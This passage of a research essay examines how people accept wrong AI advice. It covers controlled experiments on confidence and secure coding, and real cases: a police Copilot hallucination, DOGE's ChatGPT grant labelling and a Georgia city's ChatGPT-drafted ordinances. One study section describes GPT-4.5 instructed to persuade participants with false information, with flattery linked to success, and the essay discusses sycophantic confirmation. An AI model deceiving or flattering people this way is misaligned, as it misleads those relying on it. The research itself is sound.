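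The function-level tests do not measure how well that agent would search. The model cannot see the calling code or run anything, so the results probably understate what an agent with full access to a system could find. But the model is given the function that contains the flaw, which an agent would first have to find among thousands. Researchers can measure the miss rate for whole systems only if they already know the systems' serious flaws. They can give an agent an old version of a program and count how many of the flaws repaired since then it finds, but the repairs may be in the model's training data, and the count leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

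## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

To learn how likely someone like the manager is to believe a false "safe", researchers have to test people rather than models. They give people hard questions and access to an AI adviser, which they often set up to give wrong advice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The manager could have concluded that she couldn't tell whether the flaw was real. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this kind of response in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some participants, chosen at random, could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always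 got these questions wrong.

Among the 314 participants in the first experiment, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those with AI declined 6 percent. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using a stock of saved wrong answers. In the repeat, participants declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

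A wrong answer cost nothing in these two experiments, so participants had little reason not to guess. In the other three, half of the conditions put money at stake: participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third experiment (812 people) stated this rule once and asked for a confidence rating after every answer. The fourth (843 people) repeated the rule with every question and dropped the ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing. The fifth (853 people) was like the fourth, except that the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. These are the shares of all questions that participants declined or answered correctly:

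| | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Third experiment, correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Fourth experiment, correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

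When AI was available, money restored only a little of participants' willingness to say "I don't know". It raised the share of questions they declined to answer by about 6 percentage points in the first two experiments and had no significant effect in the third. The researchers found no sign that AI weakened the effect of money on declining, although they had predicted it would.

Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it was not. They also got more answers right, although the available advice was equally bad in both conditions, so some of them must have ignored it or never asked for it. (One sentence in the paper states that money improved accuracy only *without* AI, but the paper's own figures show the reverse.)

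Under this payment rule, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, so guessing pays only when *p* is above 50 percent. In the fourth experiment, among participants with money at stake, those without AI got 27 percent of the questions right and 32 percent wrong, losing about 3 cents each over six questions. Those with AI got 16 percent right and 76 percent wrong, losing about 36 cents each. Both groups would have done better to decline every question.

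The third experiment is the only one with confidence ratings. Without AI or money, participants were right 28 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Participants with AI were right 10 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 75.9. Money raised confidence to 37.7 among people without AI but made no significant difference among people with AI.

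People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer some when they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has a reason to believe it. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same six questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right about the others. The experiments show that people readily accept a wrong answer from an AI and feel sure of it, but they can't show that people were foolish to do so. The paper also leaves open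 whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

### Advice that is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered seven reasoning problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave made the AI's advice right on about half the questions so that they could measure its benefits as well as its harms.

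Participants with AI access had a GPT-4o chatbot next to each problem and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants always typed in their own final answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a university laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those without AI solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Those with AI solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. The AI group's averages include the problems on which they never opened the chat, which were nearly half. When they asked the AI, they followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

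These figures can also be used to defend relying on AI. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the problems and people treat its answers as they did here, their average score is

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

This equals the unaided score of 45.8 when *q* is about 36 percent. A chatbot that was right 40 percent of the time would have raised the average score, because people do badly on these problems on their own. The manager can't apply that figure to her case, since a test score counts all errors equally and a false "safe" could be far worse for her than a false alarm.

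Participants with AI rated their overall confidence at 77.0 percent, nearly 12 points higher than the 65.3 percent reported by those without it. With half of the advice right, accuracy rose by only about 5 points, from 46 to 51 percent. People who got more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Unlike in the film quiz, confidence was much higher than accuracy even without AI. People often know that they can't remember a film, but a reasoning problem with a tempting wrong answer doesn't feel difficult.

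Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The experiments recorded participants' answers but not how closely they scrutinised the AI's, so a participant who studied the explanation and found it convincing looks the same in the data as one who copied the number. Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so in the first experiment, but the second experiment found no such relationship.

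The second experiment tested the effect of a deadline, which the manager also had. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per problem and the rest had unlimited time. Everyone could use the AI on all but one randomly placed problem. On that problem, the deadline lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, counting unanswered problems as wrong. People with a deadline did not use the AI more often (49.9 percent of problems, versus 53.9 percent without a deadline) or follow its wrong answers more often (72.3 versus 74.6 percent).

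Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3 percent of the problems when the AI was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. These people chose to use it, so they may differ from the others in other ways. Still, a good chatbot seems most useful to someone in a hurry, who would do badly alone. That makes it harder to blame the manager for asking a chatbot two days before a release.

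In the third experiment, about half of the 450 online participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They were also more accurate than that group, both on problems with wrong advice (45.5 versus 30.7 percent) and on problems with right advice (81.0 versus 68.5 percent).

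Even so, wrong advice lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 percentage points from the 64.2 percent they achieved on problems without AI. By the same calculation, a chatbot would have to be right about 53 percent of the time to help people trying this hard.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of payment, because everyone who was paid also got feedback. Seeing the chatbot fail gives participants a reason to doubt it next time, whether or not they are paid. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment alone and also found that people relied on the AI less, though their task and payments were different.

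In the third experiment, confidence averaged 82.2 percent on problems with AI and 77.5 percent on the one without. It was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong, and payment with feedback did not change it significantly. Still, answers that people rated 10 points higher in confidence had 22 percent better odds of being correct.

### Programmers with an AI assistant

The manager's developer may also use AI, and her belief that the download page is secure may depend on it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who had an assistant running on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with 14 who did not. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15 percent were professionals. Everyone could search the internet and had up to two hours. Codex is now several generations old, so the study is a better guide to how people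 judge their own work than to what current assistants write.

Two raters judged the solutions, and the analysis covers five tasks. The table gives the share of participants whose solution was secure, whether or not it fully worked.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
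| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The folder task resembles the clinic's problem because the program had to refuse requests for files that the user should not see. The assistant often suggested checking that the requested path began with the permitted folder, `/safedir`. A request for `/safedir/../private` passes that check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. One participant asked the assistant for the restriction, received this kind of check and submitted it.

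The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests when it describes the assisted code as "significantly less secure". Some differences were significant in simple comparisons, such as the greater share of insecure encryption (*p* = 0.017). In an analysis of all five tasks that adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). The effect was not significant in any of the single-task analyses after correction for multiple tests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person's solution changes that group's percentage by about 7 points.

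On every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it. Among people whose encryption was insecure, those with the assistant rated its security 3.5 on average, and those without rated it 2.0. Within the assisted group, people who wrote secure solutions trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for people whose solutions were insecure. Distrust may have led people to check the code more carefully, or better programmers may have recognised bad suggestions.

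Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less harm. They gave 58 computer science students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, with or without suggestions from an early Codex model. The students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than the others', and the researchers concluded that the effect on security was small. In the assisted students' code, the students had written 63 percent of the bugs themselves, and 36 percent came from suggestions they had accepted.

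The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm. Perry and colleagues saw worse security in the Python and JavaScript tasks. The students in *Lost at C* also had days to correct mistakes and a set of tests that showed whether their program worked. The study's research questions covered how well the code worked, how secure it was and where the bugs came from, so it does not compare participants' confidence.

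In a more recent experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience. Each did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without any AI. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to write a program that gets a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail account. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be assessed for security as well as function.

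Copilot helped developers a great deal in writing programs that worked. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes, while 10 of 22 did so without it, in an average of 62 minutes. Everyone completed the connection task, taking 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without.

No solution was fully secure in either condition. For example, none of the developers made the program confirm that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the connection. A few kinds of mistake were slightly less common with Copilot, but none of the differences was significant. Since nobody wrote a fully secure solution without AI, the experiment could compare mistakes but could not show whether an assistant prevents people from writing fully secure code.

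Most developers believed their solutions were secure. Eight of the 44 rated their unaided solution as insecure, and three rated their Copilot solution that way. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' earlier finding, but it could be due to chance. The unaided ratings are more informative because they show that most professionals overestimated the security of their code even without AI. If the manager's developer had assured her from memory that the download page was fine, that assurance might have been false too.

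Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The developers' programs ran, and a missing certificate check produces no error message. One participant in the older study wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code and submitted the code when it passed, although it was insecure. A working program can stop people from looking for problems, much as the feeling of clarity Nguyen describes does.

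### Whether people can recognise a bad adviser

A developer whose insecure program works, or a manager whose flawed page has not yet been attacked, gets no sign that the advice was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can notice bad advice without such a sign. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

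The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The participants' instructions included a warning that "the advisor may not always be correct".

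In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser that had been right all four times before persuaded 95 percent of its group to switch answers, the one that had been right half of the time persuaded 80 percent, and the one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61 percent. The researchers expected only about 40 percent to switch by chance, since they had chosen a question on which each participant felt unsure.

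The effect on confidence was even larger. Average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 percent, while accuracy went from 51 percent before the conversation to 47 percent after it. The adviser was about as persuasive when arguing for a false answer (82 percent) as for a true one (76 percent), with no significant difference. The conversations do not seem to have helped these students tell good arguments from bad ones.

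Feedback did help participants judge the adviser. Over the first four questions, those whose adviser was always wrong became less willing to accept its challenges, and in the exit survey they correctly reported that it had often been wrong. But they considered honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

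In the second experiment, with 128 students, participants were never told the correct answers, and the adviser's past accuracy made no difference to how persuasive it was. Across all four experiments, people without feedback accepted advice from a consistently wrong model 48 percent of the time and from a consistently right one 38 percent of the time. With feedback, they accepted the wrong model's advice 21 percent of the time and the right model's 67 percent. This is a serious problem for Goldman's advice to judge advisers by their track records, because even after five conversations with an adviser, people had no record to judge it by until somebody told them the correct answers.

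Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers, who were other participants. People accepted advice from the AI 83 percent of the time and from humans 65 percent. Conversations were more persuasive than the AI's answer alone, which suggests that the explanations and replies also influenced people.

The AI in this experiment had to talk people out of an answer they had already given, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, but the finding is relevant to sycophancy. The manager's chatbot had an easier task because it only had to confirm what she hoped was true.

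*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence matched the answers' accuracy less closely than the models' confidence did, and they were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. This gap narrowed for all three models when the explanations matched the model's confidence, though it generally did not close. A model may therefore have useful information about how likely it is to be wrong that doesn't reach a person who reads "the risk is low".

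### From quiz questions to decisions about danger

None of these experiments tested officials making high-stakes decisions. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and even the professional developers were writing code that nobody would use. The manager has more at stake than they did, which might make her more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy.

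But participants in the experiments earned money for a correct answer whether or not it was convenient. The manager, by contrast, benefits immediately from closing the report, because the release can go ahead on Thursday, while the consequences of being wrong may come years later or fall on the patients. Larger stakes would not necessarily make her behave more like the participants who were paid for accuracy.

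Researchers planted most of the wrong advice, so the experiments measure how often people accept a model's error. Estimating how often people are falsely reassured also requires the model's miss rate. Of the 10,000 invented companies, 200 had a serious flaw that the model called safe. If their managers followed wrong advice 80 percent of the time, as participants did when they asked for advice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 160 companies would leave the flaw in place and 40 would catch the error. If the model missed a tenth as many flaws, 16 companies would leave the flaw in place.

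That calculation assumes that people would treat the better model the same way. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. People using a model that makes fewer mistakes would have fewer chances to see one, so they might accept an even larger share of the errors that remain.

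## What records, audits and inquiries show inside organisations

In the experiments, researchers knew the right answers and usually arranged the AI's mistakes. When an official relies on a wrong answer at work, outsiders learn of it only if somebody investigates, sues or asks for the records. The few cases revealed this way can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show what people did with a model's answers when making real decisions.

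To compare these cases with the manager's, we need to know what somebody asked the model, who was competent to check the answer, what check took place and what the organisation decided.

### West Midlands Police and the football ban

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. The city's safety advisory group, which includes the police, had told Villa not to give visiting supporters any tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there a year earlier.

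The Home Secretary asked the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to examine the police's assessment. His preliminary findings, in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), draw on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. They list eight inaccuracies in a written report that the force gave the safety advisory group. One was a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. An interviewee told inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

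Anyone could have caught the invented match by looking up West Ham's results. The errors about Amsterdam did more to make Maccabi's supporters look dangerous. The report accused a crowd of 500 to 600 of them of serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but the official Dutch reports mention only one reported assault, on one driver. The report also accused them of throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch police told inspectors that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

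Cooke links only the invented match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. People also made mistakes, such as the police report's figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, which Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had used 1,200 officers and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Nobody can now establish exactly what they said on the call, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes threw them away after writing them up in an email.

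Whether AI contributed to the ban depends partly on the order of events in October 2025.

| Date | What the police gave the safety group | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | An oral briefing | Broadly accurate, apart from a remark about burned flags |
| 10 October | A letter to the chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale | Several errors, with some of the information coming from an AI search |
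| 16 October | A second oral briefing, at the meeting that decided on the ban | None of the letter's errors |
| 24 October | A written report, for a fresh look at the decision | Errors from the letter and new ones, including the invented match |

AI-derived claims therefore reached the group's chair six days before the ban. Cooke adds that the letter's errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. But the force had already turned against admitting away supporters after talking to the Dutch police on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports. It also had sound intelligence about tension in Birmingham and calls to protest. Copilot's claims added to the case for the ban, but the evidence doesn't show that the group would have decided differently without them.

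The force has a dedicated intelligence unit that could have checked the written report, but Cooke found that some of the material bypassed the unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force could also have asked the Dutch police, who told *The Sunday Times* that they didn't recognise parts of it. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received.

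Like Hardwig's layperson, the other members of the safety group had good reason to think that the police had good reasons. The committee accepts that they would not have wished to second-guess a partner. It still criticises them for not challenging claims about events on the public record, and for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more afterwards. The claims also looked more trustworthy as they were passed on. Whoever ran the search knew that the answer came from Copilot, but the chair read it in a letter from a senior police officer.

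The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told the chief constable, Guildford, about it at first. In December 2025 he told MPs that the invented match came from "social media scraping". In January 2026 he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for failing to look into the matter between the two hearings.

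The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stresses that its misconduct notices need not lead to disciplinary proceedings. It also says the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, but the group had made its decision eight days earlier, so the report can only have helped to keep the ban in place.

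The police raised a false alarm by exaggerating a danger. Cooke and the committee both conclude that confirmation bias affected the force's assessment of the Maccabi supporters. Copilot's claims fitted what the force already believed, which may be why nobody checked them. The inquiries describe the Copilot request only as a search or a query, so they do not show whether its wording invited an alarming answer.

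The committee found that the force had also played down the danger *to* Maccabi's supporters, although people in Birmingham had threatened to arm themselves. This error is closer to false reassurance, but the committee does not attribute it to Copilot.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had put under Elon Musk, used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

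The officials wanted to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the question they put to ChatGPT: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and be shorter than 120 characters. The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could count, and the format left hardly any room for a qualified answer.

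McMahon said the prompts were ill-defined and lacked context, according to the Miami Herald. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* gives one of her examples. The officials had used ChatGPT to label as DEI *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology that contains short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

It is hard to say whether the model made a mistake here, because nobody has defined DEI. The anthology concerns a persecuted minority, so a careful human reader might also say that it relates to diversity, but a reader who takes DEI to mean hiring policies and staff training would say that it doesn't. Without a definition, nobody can show that the label is wrong or calculate an error rate for the sorting. By contrast, if the manager's chatbot wrongly rates the flaw as minor, her developer can refute the rating by downloading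 another clinic's patient list.

The endowment had people who knew the projects and an established process for reviewing them. Katersky and Charalambous (2026), in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, quote McMahon's finding that DOGE's review did not "even resemble" that process. *Minnesota Lawyer* reports that she highlighted how little two of the officials, who came from tech backgrounds, understood about the grants. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a law firm's summary, adds that DOGE staff overrode the recommendations of the endowment's leaders. The staff used a chatbot's labels to make the decision.

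The manager's case is otherwise different. She didn't know whether she faced a danger, and she acted on what the chatbot led her to believe. The DOGE officials had already decided what kind of grant they wanted to cancel, and ChatGPT helped them find examples faster than they could have by reading the proposals. They might have used a keyword search for the same purpose. Nobody involved was asking whether something was safe.

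The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, quotes the grounds for the ruling in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the officials had no authority from Congress to make them. According to SDNY Blog's summary of the opinion, *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, McMahon found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end. The ruling does not measure ChatGPT's accuracy, and more accurate labels would not have given the officials authority from Congress.

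The government argued that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and did not excuse what the government had done with it. The ruling makes officials answerable for decisions they reach through a chatbot, which may lead others to check more carefully. The correction took thirteen months for these grantees, and the order did not require the government to pay the money immediately.

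### Kingsland's ordinances

The fullest record of everyday use comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, USA. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, who runs the city's administration. The history contains 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all from a free account, which gives access to fewer models than a paid one.

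By December 2025, Spell had heard that a data centre might be coming to Kingsland, which had no rules for building one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, had been considering and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for his city. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after a member praised the work and said they didn't know who had put it together.

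Parts of the ordinance didn't fit Kingsland. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which summarises Hsieh's findings, the ordinance referred to a Heavy Industrial district that the city's zoning code reportedly does not have. It also let Spell's office approve alternatives to the required cooling system, although Kingsland usually leaves such approvals to its planning commission or council. The rules on noise and cooling came from DeKalb's draft. But whether Kingsland has a Heavy Industrial district is a local fact, like whether the clinic company's server checks permissions. A model can't work it out from how cities usually organise zoning, but somebody with the zoning code open could have checked it in minutes.

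An earlier ordinance shows what can happen when a competent person does read the text. In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for rules on backflow, in which used water runs back into the clean supply. ChatGPT wrote them, then offered in turn a fully formatted version, a schedule of fees and a guide to putting the rules into practice. Spell answered "yes" each time. The conversation lasted three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Two weeks later, the council approved the package almost word for word.

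Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, had read the ordinance before it went to the council. When Hsieh asked him about the fees, he did not recognise the $50 inspection charge. He also said the $25 annual fee for registering a device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it only once.

Spell told *Transformer* that "every single ordinance does get human review". That may be true, but a review verifies a text only if it would probably catch an error. Gaddy knew the subject, and the wrong fee still got through. Someone who reads a document to see whether it makes sense will probably accept a $25 annual fee, since many cities charge such fees. To catch the error, a reviewer has to ask who decided on each number.

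*El País* describes a Kingsland ordinance that required tiny homes to stand at least 152 metres from existing housing developments. Spell couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked him the reason for part of a resolution that paused apartment construction, he replied that Hsieh would have to ask GPT. The drafts Spell had asked for included decisions about what residents must pay and where they may build.

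Spell also received a warning in April 2026, when Emily Floore, who directs a local river conservation group, told him that the council had passed the data centre ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. He wrote a follow-up email to her and asked ChatGPT to reword it so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. This was a request for help with drafting. It would have been a case of false reassurance about a legal risk if he had asked whether the law required a hearing and ChatGPT had wrongly told him that it didn't. Spell later told *Transformer* that the city may not have needed a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code.

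News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports a public notice, issued after Floore's warning, in which the city said that the ordinance needed more work and that the city might have skipped procedural steps. The notice included an apology from Spell, which he had also drafted with ChatGPT. On 11 May, the council voted 4–0 to withdraw the ordinance and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

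A city like this has strong reasons to use a chatbot. Spell often does work that would otherwise fall to an in-house lawyer, grant writer or press officer. The city also needed rules quickly, because eleven days after the council passed the ordinance, a businessman asked to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Without ChatGPT, the city might have copied DeKalb's draft with fewer changes or had no rules at all. It could have spent an hour comparing the new draft with the zoning code and still saved most of the time. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI, told *Transformer* that she sees officials adopt a chatbot's text without checking it or fitting it to local conditions.

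### Safety rules, clinical notes and bug reports

The US Transportation Department plans to draft safety rules with Gemini, Google's model, which would apply Spell's method to rules with more at stake. A federal department should find it easier than Kingsland to have specialists check a draft. Judging by the Kingsland fees, those specialists would need to trace each number to its source, not just check that the draft makes sense. People also take a safety limit as reassurance that they are safe enough if they stay within it. If the model supplied a plausible but unsupported limit and nobody traced it, companies that followed the rule would rely on that reassurance without using a chatbot themselves. For now, this is only a risk in a plan, so it cannot count as a case of harm.

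The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs has reported on the use of chatbots for clinical notes, which can give false reassurance by omitting information. Suppose a chatbot summarises a patient's visit and leaves out a drug allergy. The next doctor may assume the patient has no allergies, even though nothing in the note is false. The clinician who saw the patient is best placed to notice the omission, but the note will look complete unless they compare it with what the patient said. The inspector general's warning doesn't establish how often such omissions reach a patient.

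Curl ended its bug bounty because of junk reports. These were false alarms, and they went to the maintainers, who know the code best. Curl's experience shows little about false assurances, because people rarely write to maintainers when a chatbot finds nothing wrong.

### How far the cases generalise

Each of these cases became public because something went wrong or because somebody went looking for problems. Counting only such cases would make nearly every use of a chatbot in government look like a failure, whatever the true failure rate. *Transformer* cites a survey in which more than 40 percent of US public sector employees said they had used AI tools for work in 2025. Most of that use has drawn no attention from courts or the press.

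OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a wider and much more ordinary set of records, chat histories from cities in Washington State. An employee in Everett uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. This is safer than asking the model for a verdict, because people can weigh the considerations it lists. An employee in Bellingham wanted advice on persuading the city to pay for climate action. Many others asked for help with cover letters for new jobs.

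Kingsland's history comes closer to a fair sample, because it covers nearly three years of one official's use and includes the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Researchers could draw 200 of the 1,974 sessions at random, check each answer against the facts and estimate how often Spell received and used a wrong one. But the result would apply only to one man with a free account. A news report on the same history can't provide that estimate, because reporters select the striking sessions.

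The cases are better evidence about how errors get through. In each of the three main cases, somebody with relevant knowledge was available. The police bypassed their intelligence unit, DOGE's staff overrode the endowment's leaders, and Gaddy read the ordinance but missed the fees. All three cases had a human in the loop, so it is more useful to ask whether a person with the right knowledge compared the model's claims with an independent source.

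Better models would prevent some of these errors. A current model with web search might well have found that Maccabi and West Ham never played each other. But it could not have found what Kingsland planned to charge for registering a device unless somebody had given it that information.

### The missing case of false reassurance

Nobody in these cases did what the manager did. No known inquiry has established that an institution dropped an expert's security warning because a chatbot said there was no danger. Such cases probably exist, since organisations also set warnings aside without chatbots, but this is an inference rather than a documented finding.

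The absence of known cases may not be good evidence that they are rare, because there are several reasons to doubt that most cases become public. The first is that harm may not be traced back to the decision that caused it. The football supporters learned of the ban when the group announced it, and the grantees received termination letters, so both groups knew what they had lost and whom to blame. If the manager closes the report, the release goes ahead on Thursday and nothing else happens. If somebody downloads the patient lists a year later, investigators will first look for the flaw in the page. They may never learn that a researcher had reported it, and even if they do, they may not think to ask for the manager's chat history.

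The chat history may also be unavailable. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions in which officials had worked on laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Kingsland handed over a full history. Public bodies like these have to answer requests for records, but the manager's company does not, and even a public body would withhold a document like a security warning. According to OPB, the Washington cities blacked out parts of their chats that contained sensitive computer code or details of a police investigation.

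In some places, the law allows officials to keep chatbot conversations private. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) concerns a request for the Louisville city government's ChatGPT histories. It compares them to notes on an employee's yellow pad, which are exempt from the state's open records law and which officials may keep or destroy as they like. *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, a commentary from the *Kentucky Law Journal*, explains that the decision relied on Louisville's policy, which requires a person to review and edit everything a chatbot produces before it becomes a finished product. The chatbot's answers therefore count as drafts, and residents can't compare them with what the city published to find out whether the review took place. The decision covers only that policy, and other chat histories in Kentucky may still be public.

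People may also be unable or unwilling to report that they used a chatbot. West Midlands Police gave MPs two wrong explanations for the invented match. The true explanation emerged only after the Home Secretary ordered an inspection, a parliamentary committee held two hearings and a newspaper questioned the Dutch police. Few ignored bug reports will get that much attention. An employee who used a chatbot without permission has a reason to keep quiet about it, and a manager who receives a colleague's assurance may not know that it came from a chatbot.

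Even a complete record might not show why a manager closed a report. Suppose investigators found the researcher's email, the chatbot's "low risk" answer and the closed report, all from the same afternoon. If the manager also had a release due in two days and no budget for a review, she might have closed the report anyway. To show that the chatbot made the difference, investigators would need something like a message, sent before she read the answer, in which she planned to delay the release. The same difficulty arose with the football ban, even though inspectors had recordings of the meetings and could interview the people who took part.

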